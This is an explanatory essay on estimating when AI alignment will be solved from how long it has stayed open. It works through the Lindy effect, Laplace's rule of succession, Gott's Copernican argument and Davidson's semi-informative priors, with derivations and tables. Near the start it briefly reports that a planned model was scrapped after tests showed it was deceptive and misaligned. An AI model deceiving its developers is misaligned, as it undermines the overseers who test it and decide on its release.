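# Forecasting when an unsolved research problem will be solved from how long it has stayed open, applied to AI alignment

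## What the age of an unsolved problem can tell a forecaster

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Nobody has solved it. If the first attempts date from 2000, the problem will have been open for 26 years at the end of 2026. A forecaster who wants to know how likely a solution is in the ten years after that could study the research, or could ignore nearly everything about it and reason from the 26 years. The second method produces an elapsed-time prior, which is a probability distribution over when someone will solve a problem, based mainly on how long or how hard people have tried without success. The best-known related ideas are the Lindy effect, Laplace's rule of succession and an argument by the astrophysicist Richard Gott.

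### Why anyone wants a date

Alignment failures already affect which models companies release. In autumn 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. The larger worry is about future systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but was still very worried about later ones.

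The kind of system at issue is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines it as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no higher cost than the human. In *The Problem* (2024), staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, predict an unprecedented catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade. They would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away.

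Anyone who takes forecast dates for AGI seriously also needs one for alignment. If a solution will probably come well before AGI, there is time for funders to support slow foundational work. If it will probably come after, funding efforts to slow AI development or contain unaligned systems looks better by comparison. Forecasts would also help funders choose between problems. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out that funders would like to rank projects by comparing future benefits with present costs, but can't work out the costs of a problem whose difficulty they don't know even to an order of magnitude. His examples include an economical fusion reactor and "a concrete description of our values", which is close to a part of alignment. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but its cost can be estimated. Funders choose among problems of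 unknown difficulty anyway, so they are already making some judgment about the odds, whether or not they write it down.

### What 26 failures rule out

The vocabulary comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with lifespans. Let T be the time from the first attempt to the solution. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, describes the distribution of T with two functions. The survival function, S(t) = Pr(T > t), is the probability that the problem is still unsolved at time t. The hazard rate, λ(t), is the chance of a solution in the next short interval, given none so far; in exact terms it is the probability density of T at t divided by S(t). Each function determines the other:

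S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du)

so a high hazard rate makes survival fall fast, and a constant rate k gives the exponential curve S(t) = e^(−kt).

It is often easier to count in trials, or units of attempt, such as a calendar year, a year of one researcher's work, or a 1% rise in the total effort so far. If we use calendar years for now and suppose that each has the same chance p of bringing a solution, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If we date alignment from 2000, n is 26.

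| Chance of a solution per year | Probability of 26 failures in a row | Chance of a solution in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3% | 89% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 65% |
| 5% | 26% | 40% |
| 2% | 59% | 18% |
| 1% | 77% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 1% |

The age of an unsolved problem is evidence about how much total work it needs. Cotton-Barratt models a problem as having a fixed difficulty D, with no solution until researchers have spent D resources and a complete one after that. If they have spent z without success, D is larger than z, so the forecaster rules out every smaller value and rescales the remaining probabilities. Alignment, for example, needed more than five years at the effort people gave it. Age is also evidence about the chance of a solution per year, which the table shows. A yearly chance of 20% is nearly incompatible with the record, and 10% fits it poorly.

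A long record of failure is good evidence against optimism, but it gives little evidence of how pessimistic to be. Among the lower rates in the table, a 1% chance per year and a 0.1% chance per year both make 26 failures unsurprising, yet the first implies about ten times the chance of a solution in the next decade.

### One update, worked through

Suppose a forecaster in 2000 considers two hypotheses. Alignment is easy, with a 10% chance of a solution each year, or it is hard, with a 1% chance. The forecaster gives each a probability of one half. These starting probabilities are the prior. Bayes' rule says to multiply each one by the probability that its hypothesis gave to what then happened, and to rescale so that the results add up to 1:

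P(easy | 26 failures) = (0.5 × 0.065) / (0.5 × 0.065 + 0.5 × 0.770) ≈ 0.08

The posterior probability is about 8% that the problem is easy and 92% that it is hard. In 2000 the forecaster would have put the chance of a solution at 5.5% in the coming year and 37% in the coming decade. At the end of 2026 those estimates should be 1.7% and 14%.

The forecaster's estimate fell in this example because the years without a solution shifted probability from the higher hazard rate to the lower one. Both hypotheses have a constant rate, so alignment did not get harder over time. Ord makes the point with a radioactive isotope of unknown half-life, whose expected remaining life grows the longer one watches it survive: "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed." A problem's age therefore doesn't change the estimate of a forecaster who already knows the rate. Someone certain of 1%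 a year in 2000 should be certain of 1% a year now. Ord gives human lifespans as a practical case, since anyone who has seen a mortality table built from millions of lives learns very little about death rates from one more person's survival to a given age.

The forecast also depends heavily on which hypotheses the forecaster starts with. Another 26 years of failure would lower the ten-year probability only from 14% to 10%, because it can never drop below the 9.6% that the hard hypothesis implies. If the hard hypothesis had been a 0.1% chance a year, the same record would give a ten-year probability of 5% at the end of 2026. Davidson found the same dependence when he applied a fuller version of the method to AGI, counting failures from 1956. In his framework, a probability below about 5% for AGI by 2036 had to come mainly from believing, before AI research began, that AGI would probably take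 hundreds or thousands of years, rather than from the failures since.

### A hard problem or a bad approach

So far we have treated every year without a solution as evidence about the problem, but some of that evidence may be about the methods. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), the economist Nicholas Wu models a researcher who doesn't know whether an approach is valid or how hard the problem is. A flawed approach never works, a valid one works slowly if the problem is hard, and the researcher sees only that nothing has worked yet.

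A yearly version of this model gives a different result for the easy and hard hypotheses above. Suppose all 26 years went into a single approach that had an even chance of being valid. The probability that alignment is hard then rises from 50% to only 62%, rather than to 92% as before, because a flawed approach would explain the failures just as well. The old approach now has about a 0.5% chance of success in the coming year. A new approach with the same even chance of being valid would have a 2.2% chance, not far below the 2.75% that any approach had at the start. If work on the old approach kept failing indefinitely, the probability that alignment is hard would drift back towards 50%, because the approach would almost certainly be flawed, and the failure of a flawed approach is not evidence of how hard the problem is.

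How much weight a forecaster should give the 26 years therefore depends on how many different approaches researchers tried in that time. The simple update is about right if they tried many unrelated approaches, but too pessimistic if most of the work shared one wrong assumption.

### When to reason from age

Most forecasts of research don't rely on a problem's age. If a quantity measures progress and rises steadily, forecasters can extrapolate it, as Davidson recommends for the number of transistors on a chip or American output per person. They can also break the problem into parts. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) contrasts Davidson's method with that of his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who compared AI systems with the human brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative one. For alignment, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith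 (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, sets out a picture of how the problem gets solved at a technical level. An argument of that kind can be much more informative than the problem's age, if it is right. But counting finished steps can mislead because, as Cotton-Barratt warns, a single sub-question may account for essentially all of the difficulty, in which case progress on the others hardly shortens the wait.

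An elapsed-time prior leaves out all such evidence. Davidson asks his reader to imagine having gone into isolation in 1956 and receiving a yearly letter that reports only how much money, labour and computing had gone into AI research and that AGI had not arrived. The method suits problems for which such a letter would contain a fair share of what anyone reliably knows. Davidson requires that the forecaster be deeply uncertain about the problem's difficulty and have no evidence pointing to a particular duration or a latest possible date. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for this uncertainty is that the forecaster should not be more than 30% confident that the difficulty lies between X and 10X, for any X. The method doesn't suit the next British election, which has a latest possible date, or a new iPhone with an announced release date, for which nobody needs a prior.

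The condition about deadlines is needed because these distributions have long tails, so forcing nearly all the probability before an end-point concentrates it near the start. In Davidson's example, a forecaster knows that AGI needs at least 10²⁰ computer operations and is 90% sure that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. If each tenfold increase is a trial, the method puts more than half of the probability below 10²³, even though the forecaster had no reason to favor such low values.

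Alignment meets the conditions reasonably well. Estimates of its difficulty range very widely, no agreed measure shows what fraction of the work is finished, and there is no date by which a solution is nearly certain. AGI may set a date by which people need a solution, but that doesn't mean they will have one by then. Alignment fits least well with the requirement that other evidence be scarce. A specialist who reads test results and follows the arguments about training methods knows a good deal beyond how long the problem has been open, and should treat the elapsed-time figure as a starting point.

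A forecaster can easily put some of that knowledge back. One who can see that no solution will arrive in the next three years can add three failures in advance, which lowers the 14% in the worked example to 9.5%. When Davidson conditioned on no AGI by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%. A forecaster can also predict an earlier event. In a working paper that MIRI's *New Paper* introduces, Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen tried to predict when it would become clear how much work remained before AGI, reasoning that the path might become clear well before AGI arrived.

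### The choices a forecaster has to make

The worked example hid a number of decisions behind round figures. A real forecast has to make them openly, and roughly in this order:

1. Choose the target. "Alignment is solved" could mean a method that works on today's models or one that holds for systems far more capable than people, and those are different forecasts.
2. Choose the start date, from which failures count as evidence. The year 2000 gives 26 of them.
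3. Choose the trial. A calendar year with a handful of researchers counts the same as one with thousands, unless the trial measures effort.
4. Decide how the hazard rate behaves: constant, rising as methods improve, or falling as researchers use up the promising ideas.
5. Set the first-trial probability, which is the chance, judged before any attempt, that the first trial succeeds. Davidson's semi-informative priors draw this number from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one.
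6. Make allowances for a sudden new method, and for the possibility that no solution exists. The headline of The Information's article attributes that last suggestion to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.
7. Combine forecasts, if a solution needs answers to several subproblems or if more than one model of the problem seems plausible.
8. Test the procedure on old problems whose solution dates are known.
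9. Put the result to use, which for alignment mostly means setting it beside a forecast for AGI.

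## Three rules that use age alone

The Lindy effect, Laplace's rule of succession and Gott's argument each turn a problem's age directly into a forecast. In the worked example, the forecaster had to choose two hazard rates before counting any failures, and the answer depended heavily on that choice. With these rules the forecaster doesn't have to choose hazard rates, but each rule has a prior built in, and the prior matters a lot for a problem that nobody has ever solved. In their most defensible forms, the rules put the chance of a solution to alignment in the ten years after 2026 at 27% or 28%, about twice the 14% in the worked example.

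### The Lindy effect

The Lindy effect is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians met at night to talk shop. In *The New Republic* in 1964, Albert Goldman reported a belief that a comedian who took on a weekly television show would probably not survive the first season, while one who stuck to specials and guest appearances could go on for years. This sounds more like a fixed stock of jokes running out than like the modern idea, and Ord thinks it is unclear whether Goldman was describing the same principle. The modern idea dates from 1982, when the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot wrote that a person's collected works, however long so far, will on average grow by the same amount again. In 2012 the essayist Nassim Taleb extended this to anything without a natural upper limit on its lifespan. By Taleb's reckoning, a book in print for forty years should last another forty,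 and if it survives ten more years, it should then last another fifty.

The broad form of the Lindy effect, in which expected remaining life grows with age, does not produce a numerical forecast. A narrow form sets remaining life equal to age, but the forecaster must still decide whether "remaining life" means the mean or the median.

Suppose first that the mean remaining life is always p times the age t. In terms of the survival function S,

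∫ₜ^∞ S(u) du = p · t · S(t)

Differentiating both sides gives −S = pS + ptS′, or S′/S = −(1 + 1/p)/t. The solution is a power law known as the Pareto distribution:

S(t) = (t₀/t)^α for t ≥ t₀, with α = 1 + 1/p

Here t₀ is the problem's current age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, derives the power law the same way in its appendix, following Iddo Eliazar's 2017 work. If mean remaining life equals current age, p is 1 and the exponent α is 2.

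If the median remaining life equals the age, a problem that has reached age t has an even chance of reaching 2t. This means S(2t)/S(t) = 2^(−α) = 1/2, so α = 1.

The two versions can't both be true of the same problem. The mean version has an exponent of 2, which makes the median remaining life 41% of the age. The median version has an exponent of 1, which makes the mean remaining life infinite. For alignment, which has been open for 26 years, the mean version gives a 48% chance of a solution within ten years and a 50% chance by 2037. The median version gives a 28% chance within ten years and a 50% chance by the end of 2052.

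Mandelbrot and Taleb both wrote about averages, which would favor the higher figure. But Laplace's and Gott's reasoning both lead to an exponent of 1, and Ord counts the link with Laplace in favor of the median. An exponent of 1 makes the mean infinite, but this doesn't affect a ten-year forecast, because it comes entirely from the small chance of durations far longer than any on record.

### Laplace's rule of succession

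Pierre-Simon Laplace wanted to know how strongly a run of identical outcomes supports the expectation of another. Suppose that each trial succeeds with the same unknown chance p, and that before the first trial every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This is a uniform prior. After s successes in n trials, Bayes' rule gives each value of p a weight proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of p under those weights:

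∫₀¹ pˢ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp / ∫₀¹ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

The last step uses the standard integral ∫₀¹ pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ dp = a! b!/(a + b + 1)!, and most of the factors then cancel. After n trials with no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). If each calendar year is a trial, alignment has a 1 in 28 chance, or 3.6%, of being solved in 2027.

Compounding 3.6% over ten years would give 30%, which is slightly too high, because each further failure should lower the estimate for the following year. The chance that the next trial fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2), the chance that the one after it also fails is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. When we multiply m of these fractions together, each numerator cancels the denominator before it:

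P(no success in m more trials | n failures) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

For alignment this is 27/37, which leaves a 27% chance of a solution.

Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1. Later writers ridiculed him for it. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, a history of the formula, defends him by quoting his next sentence, which said that the odds were incomparably greater for anyone who understood what regulates days and seasons. Laplace meant the calculation to cover only what repetition alone can support, which is rather little. Zabell uses the formula for a run of trials to show that the chance of the sun rising every day for the next 4,000 years is only 56%.

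### Gott's argument from a random visit

In *A grim reckoning* (1997), Gott describes how he came up with his rule on holiday in 1969, when he visited the eight-year-old Berlin Wall and wondered how long it would last. He had no special knowledge of East-West relations, but he had not come to see the wall go up or come down, so he reasoned that he was seeing it at a random moment in its life. There was then a 50% chance that he was in the middle half of that life, with between a quarter and three quarters of it over. In that case, the wall's future would be between a third as long and three times as long as its past. He told a friend that the wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

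The general version takes one line of algebra. Let f be the fraction of the total lifespan that has already passed, and suppose it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The remaining time is (1 − f)/f times the age, which is at least Y times the age whenever f is at most 1/(1 + Y). So

P(remaining time ≥ Y × age) = 1/(1 + Y)

Setting Y to 39 gives a 1/40, or 2.5%, chance that the remaining time exceeds 39 times the age, and setting it to 1/39 gives a 97.5% chance that it exceeds 1/39 of the age. The remaining time therefore has a 95% chance of falling between 1/39 and 39 times the age. Gott calls this the Copernican estimate, after the principle that an observer's position is probably not special, and later tested it on Broadway plays and world leaders. For alignment, the interval is eight months to 1,014 years.

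Setting Y to 1 gives a chance of one half, which is the median Lindy rule. The two rules agree at every value of Y, because a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 also gives a 1/(1 + Y) chance of lasting another Y times the present age.

The physicist Carlton Caves accepts the algebra but denies that it supports a forecast. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he imagines a large collection of things that began at random times. Of those in progress on a given day, half are in the first half of their lives, whatever their lifespans. But a forecaster who knows that a problem is 26 years old should compare it only with problems that stayed open for at least 26 years. The share of those still open at 36 years is S(36)/S(26), which depends on how long such problems usually last. For example, if every problem took exactly 30 years, a forecaster who knew that would expect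 a solution in four years. The share matches Gott's rule, which gives 72% in this case, at every age and horizon only if lifespans follow the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.

The same difficulty arises with human lifespans. Suppose that every year, someone estimates each person's remaining life as equal to their current age. Ord shows that half of these estimates will be too high and half too low. They are still bad estimates, because they are too low for almost every child and too high for almost everyone over eighty.

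In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), Gott also gives a Bayesian derivation of the Pareto distribution. He starts with a vague prior that weights a total lifespan of T by 1/T, so that every order of magnitude is equally likely. He multiplies this by another 1/T, because an observer who arrives at random is less likely to find a long-lived thing at one particular age. The result, 1/T², is the Pareto distribution. Caves and an earlier critic, P. Buch, objected that observers are also more likely to come across long-lived things, which cancels the second 1/T. Gott replied that the cancellation is right for someone with data on lifespans but wrong for someone with no idea of the time scale.

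They disagree less about practice. Caves would allow the rule for things with no identifiable time scale, and Gott accepts that estimates from data on similar cases may be more accurate. Such data can change a forecast substantially. In 1996 Gott applied the rule to the Chicago White Sox, who had not won the World Series since 1917, and it gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Caves points out that giving the team a one-in-thirty chance each year, as one of thirty clubs, would have produced a forecast of 26%. The White Sox won in 2005. For alignment, the closest equivalent data would be a record of how long comparable research problems took to solve.

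Gott would also not use the rule at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. The same concern applies, less strongly, to forecasts of alignment. People are asking about alignment in 2026 because AI systems have become powerful, so the timing is less random than that of a student's summer holiday. It is hard to say whether this places 2026 early or late in the life of the problem.

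### How long is a trial?

Laplace's rule needs a number of trials, but 26 years of research can be counted as 26 yearly trials or 312 monthly ones, and the choice changes the forecast. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with an invented region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. One seismologist treats the decade as a single failed trial and gets a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also pass without an earthquake. Another treats it as ten failed yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. Dividing the decade into N trials gives (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which falls towards 1/2 as N grows.

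The seismologists have the same data but different priors. One began by giving a quiet decade a chance of 1/2. The other gave each year a uniform prior, which makes the chance of ten quiet years in a row only 1/11. The same thing happens with alignment:

| Length of one trial | Chance of a solution in the first ten years, judged at the start | Chance in the ten years after 2026, given none so far |
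|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 50% | 22% |
| One year | 91% | 27% |
| One month | 99.2% | 27.7% |
| One day | 99.97% | 27.8% |

The forecast for the coming decade settles down as the trials get shorter, and Sevilla and Erdil use this to repair the rule. They credit the idea to Eric Neyman. Suppose T years of failure make up N trials. The next t years then contain Nt/T trials, and the chance of no success in them is

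(N + 1)/(N + Nt/T + 1)

Dividing top and bottom by N and letting N grow without limit gives

P(no success in the next t years) = 1/(1 + t/T)

The result no longer depends on the length of a trial. For alignment, T is 26 and t is 10, so the chance of no solution in the next decade is 26/36, or 72%, and the chance of a solution is 10/36, or 28%. If the decade passes without a solution, the chance of one in the following decade drops to 10/46, or 22%, and the date by which a solution is as likely as not moves from the end of 2052 to the end of 2072.

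This is the same formula as Gott's and the median Lindy rule, with t/T in place of Y. All three rules describe the same distribution, so their agreement on 28% isn't three separate pieces of evidence.

Sevilla and Erdil also try to derive the repair from a prior that favors no unit of time. If solutions arrive at an unknown constant rate λ, that prior gives each rate a weight of 1/λ. After T years of failure, the weight becomes e^(−λT)/λ. These weights add up to infinity because of the rates near zero, so the calculation gives the absurd result that success will certainly not come. To avoid this, they add one virtual success, one that never happened, which cancels the 1/λ and again gives 1/(1 + t/T). They acknowledge that the extra success makes low rates artificially unlikely.

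### Even odds in the first year

With no trials, Laplace's formula gives a 1/2 chance of success. A forecaster who applied it to alignment in 2000, counting each year as a trial, would have given even odds of a solution within a year. Probably no one working on the problem would have agreed. The repaired version does even worse at the start. After one month of failure, it gives a 99% chance of success within the next ten years. Sevilla and Erdil advise against using it when the record is much shorter than the forecast period.

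One defense is that the rule is only for people who know nothing. Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's work on the subject in 1764, said that such calculations suppose "a previous total ignorance of nature". Zabell thinks no such defense can work, because anyone who understands the words describing an event already knows something about it. A forecaster who understands the word "alignment" knows that it is a research problem, and that most hard research problems take longer than a year to solve.

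A better defense is that a long record outweighs the prior, so people who start with different views end up close together. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that if the order of successes and failures does not matter, then after enough trials almost any prior ends up concentrated near the observed frequency of success. This defense works for alignment only if 26 failures are enough.

We can check by lowering the ceiling on the prior. Instead of spreading the probability evenly over all yearly chances from 0 to 100%, a forecaster could spread it evenly from 0 to some lower maximum:

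| Highest yearly chance allowed | Chance of success in the first year | Chance in the next ten years, after 26 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 27% |
| 20% | 10% | 27% |
| 10% | 5% | 24% |
| 2% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 1% |

Cutting the first-year chance from an embarrassing 50% to 10% makes almost no difference to a forecast made in 2026, because 26 failures have already ruled out nearly all of the rates above 20%. The defense succeeds to that extent. But someone who thought in 2000 that the first year had a 1% chance should now say 9% for the next decade, about a third of Laplace's figure, because 26 failures are too few to distinguish one low rate from another.

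So the reply works only when the record is long compared with the wait that seemed likely beforehand. As a rough test, the first-trial probability should not be far below 1/n, which is about 4% for alignment. Sevilla and Erdil likewise warn that their rule is a poor guide when there was good reason to expect a long wait and the record is not yet long enough to outweigh that expectation.

Forecasts made with different rules converge much faster after successes than after failures. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance that Chile would have no earthquake of magnitude 8 or more between mid-2022 and the start of 2030. Using only the last three such earthquakes, their method gave 38%, while Laplace's rule with monthly trials gave 24%. Using 14 earthquakes going back to 1906, their method gave 44%, while Laplace's rule with yearly trials gave 40%. Successes can't bring alignment forecasts closer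 together in this way, because the first success would also end the wait.

De Finetti's condition that order doesn't matter is also a problem, because some years contain more research than others. If later years had a better chance of success, failures in those years are stronger evidence of difficulty than earlier failures. Counting the record as 26 equal trials would then be wrong, and adding more years wouldn't correct it.

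## Semi-informative priors and their four inputs

Laplace's rule gives the same forecast for any two unsolved problems of the same age. Davidson notes in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary of his 2021 work, that the rule would make the same predictions about AGI, a ladder to the moon and touching a goat. His framework updates on failure as Laplace's rule does, but lets the forecaster choose how likely the first attempt was to succeed. For alignment, a 1-in-100 chance of success in the first year leads to a 7.4% chance of a solution in the ten years after 2026, and a 1-in-1,000 chance leads to 1%, compared with 27% under Laplace's rule.

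### What the forecaster has to set

Anyone who applies Laplace's rule to a research problem makes four choices, often without noticing. Davidson turns each of them into an input:

| Input | What it controls | Laplace's rule applied to AGI | Davidson's main choice for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Which failures count as evidence | 1956 | 1956 |
| Trial | What counts as one attempt | A calendar year | A calendar year, or a 1% rise in research effort or computing power |
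| First-trial probability, 1/N | How easy the problem looked beforehand | 1/2 | 1/300 |
| Virtual successes, v | How slowly failures lower the estimate | 1 | 1 |

Failure before the start date should be little evidence about the chance of success after it. Davidson mostly uses 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. If a forecaster sets the inputs using common sense and comparable cases, the result is what Davidson calls a semi-informative prior. It uses more knowledge than Laplace's rule, but none about how the research is going.

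### From the inputs to a forecast

As in Laplace's rule, every trial has the same unknown chance p of success. Laplace gave all values of p equal weight. Davidson uses a beta distribution, which gives each value a weight proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

The average value of p under these weights is a/(a + b), the share of successes among a successes and b failures. So a and b, the virtual successes and virtual failures, act like counts of imaginary trials from before the start date. Laplace's uniform prior has one of each. A forecaster with one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/100 has 99 virtual failures.

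Each real failure multiplies the weight on p by 1 − p, so n failures simply raise b to b + n. The chance that the next trial succeeds is then a/(a + b + n). Writing v for a, and using the fact that the first-trial probability 1/N equals a/(a + b), we get a + b = vN and therefore

P(next trial succeeds | n failures) = v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v)

For a longer forecast, take one virtual success. The next trial fails with probability (N + n − 1)/(N + n), and when we multiply m such terms together, nearly everything cancels, as it did for Laplace:

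P(success within m more trials | n failures) = m/(N − 1 + n + m)

Setting N to 2 gives back Laplace's 10/37 for alignment.

The second formula implies that, before any failures, the chance of success within m trials reaches one half when m is N − 1, so N − 1 is the forecaster's initial median for the number of trials needed. Someone who finds it hard to judge the chance of solving a problem in its first year can instead estimate how long it would take to reach even odds.

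This solves the problem Laplace's rule had with trial length. If M is the median wait judged at the start, T the time already spent and t the length of the forecast, the formula becomes t/(M + T + t), which gives the same result whether we measure all three in years or months. With a median of 299 years, alignment has a 10/335 chance of being solved in the next decade, or 3.0%. In months the fraction is 120/4,020, which is also 3.0%.

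If M is zero, the formula is t/(T + t), which is Gott's rule. The 28% that Gott's rule gives for alignment is therefore the forecast of someone who, in 2000, expected almost no wait.

### Why 26 failures change so little

With calendar years as trials and one virtual success, the running example comes out as follows:

| First-trial probability | Chance of a solution in the first ten years, judged in 2000 | Chance in 2027 | Chance in the ten years after 2026 |
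|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 1 in 28 | 27% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 1 in 126 | 7.4% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 1 in 326 | 3.0% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 1 in 1,026 | 1.0% |

Under Laplace's rule, 26 failures reduce the yearly chance of success by a factor of 14. They reduce it by 8% for a forecaster who started at 1/300, and by less than 3% for one who started at 1/1000. The reductions differ because Laplace's rule adds the 26 real failures to one virtual failure, while the other two forecasters add them to 299 and 999.

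This is because failure is evidence only to the extent that it is surprising. A forecaster who began at 1/300 would have given 26 years without a solution a probability of 92%, while one who believed Laplace's prior would have given it 3.7%. Those 26 years should therefore change the first forecaster's beliefs very little and the second's a great deal. Yet between 2000 and the end of 2026, the median further wait grows by 26 years for both, from 299 years to 325 for the first and from one year to 27 for the second.

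With one virtual success, the ten-year forecast for alignment cannot exceed 28%, however high the first-trial probability is. Davidson found a similar limit for AGI, where the failure to build it by 2020 tended to keep the probability of AGI by 2036 below 15%. Forecasts can be arbitrarily close to zero, but a forecast that low has to come mainly from a belief that the problem was always going to be extremely hard.

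The formula also lets a forecaster replace observed failures with a lower first-trial probability. With one virtual success, someone who started at 1/100 and has seen 26 failures gives the same forecast as someone who starts today at 1/126, and both will update identically on whatever happens later. Davidson uses this for attempts that predate his start date, which a forecaster can either count as failures or account for by lowering the first-trial probability.

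### How firmly to hold the first guess

The number of virtual successes represents how confident a forecaster is in the first-year chance of success, 1/N. Someone who puts that chance at 1/100 after watching many closely similar problems take about a century each has good reason to hold on to the estimate, but someone who picked 1/100 as a compromise between "easy" and "nearly impossible" should give it up quickly. More virtual successes concentrate the prior around 1/N, and fewer spread it towards the extremes.

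The two middle columns below are Davidson's illustration, starting from a first-trial probability of 1/100. The last two apply the same settings to alignment.

| Virtual successes | Chance per trial after 50 failures | Chance per trial after 100 failures | Alignment in ten years, from 1/100 | Alignment in ten years, from 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 | 7.4% | 3.0% |
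| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 | 9.3% | 3.3% |

Davidson rejects ten virtual successes because the estimate would then fall too little after repeated failure, from 1/100 to only 1/110 after a century. If the yearly chance really were 1/100, a century of failure would have a probability of only 37%, which is surprising enough to justify a larger drop. He also rejects values as low as 0.1, which would cut the estimate from 1/100 to 1/600 after 50 years of failure that should not be very surprising. He settles on a range from 0.5 to 1, and mostly uses 1 because it gives N its simple meaning as a median.

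His case against 0.1 may be weaker for alignment. He allows that such a large update would be reasonable for someone who knew at the start that a problem was either very easy or very hard, but denies that anyone knew this about AGI. Alignment researchers are split in roughly this way, with some expecting ordinary training methods to be nearly enough and others expecting every current approach to fail. A forecaster who used 0.1 virtual successes because of this split, with a first-trial probability of 1/100, would get a 2.5% chance of a solution in the next decade, about a third of the standard figure.

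The number of virtual successes often matters less than the table suggests, because it affects how people set the first-trial probability. Suppose a forecaster is confident only that alignment had even odds of being solved within its first hundred years. With one virtual success, that means a first-trial probability of about 1/100 and a forecast of 7.4%. With half a virtual success, early failures lower the yearly chance faster, so keeping the same even odds requires a first-trial probability of about 1/68, and the forecast is 7.5%. Davidson found a similar partial cancellation for AGI.

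At its extremes, the framework reduces to models described earlier. As the number of virtual successes grows without limit, failures stop affecting the forecast and the yearly chance of a solution stays fixed, as it does for someone who was certain of 1% a year in 2000 and still is. Once a problem has lasted far longer than expected, the first-trial probability no longer affects the forecast, and the distribution becomes the power law behind the Lindy effect, with the number of virtual successes as its exponent. One virtual success gives the median version of the Lindy rule, and half a virtual success gives a very old problem even odds of lasting another three times its current age.

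The Jeffreys prior, another standard way of representing ignorance, also has a first-trial probability of 1/2 but only half a virtual success. It gives alignment a 15% chance of being solved in the next decade, compared with 27% under Laplace's prior, so the choice between two priors meant to represent ignorance can change the forecast by almost a factor of two.

### The AGI forecast of 2021

Davidson built the framework to estimate the probability of AGI by the end of 2036. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed since 1956 without AGI, and 16 years remained. Laplace's rule gives 16/81, or 20%. He thought that was far too high, because the rule gives even odds of success in the first year.

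After comparing AGI with other ambitious projects, he chose a first-trial probability of 1/300, within a favored range of 1/1000 to 1/100. This changes the calculation to 16/379, or 4.2%, with a range of 1.5% to 8.9%. Research effort and computing power were both growing unusually fast, so when he measured trials by those instead of by years, his central estimate rose to 8% and 15% respectively. His final forecast was a weighted average of the different versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible:

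| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start date | 1956 | Mostly 1956 | Mostly 2000 |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on research effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Probability of AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
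| **Probability of AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

These figures are what the method produced in 2021, not a current forecast. The 3.0% for alignment uses calendar years alone, so the comparable figure for AGI is 4.2%, not 8%, though the 4.2% covers a period six years longer. Epoch AI's explainer gives 4% as Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability, but 4% is roughly the forecast that his best guess produces. Using 4% as the input for alignment would give a ten-year forecast of 17%.

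The economist Robin Hanson was one of the academics who reviewed the work before publication. In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), he contrasted ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the outset, with papers where readers have to dig for key assumptions scattered throughout. The 8% does rest on many separate judgments. Davidson says that he set the weights in the table by intuition, and that someone could reasonably choose a first-trial probability three times higher or lower than the ones he drew from comparable cases, perhaps more. He published an interactive tool so readers could enter their own numbers.

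### Does research really work like a series of coin tosses?

Most critics have attacked the assumption that every trial has the same chance of success. In the forum comments on Epoch AI's explainer, one critic called a constant chance "utterly wrong". The critic argued that the earliest attempts at any invention have essentially no chance of complete success, and that the chance stays negligible until the prerequisites are in place, when success becomes almost inevitable.

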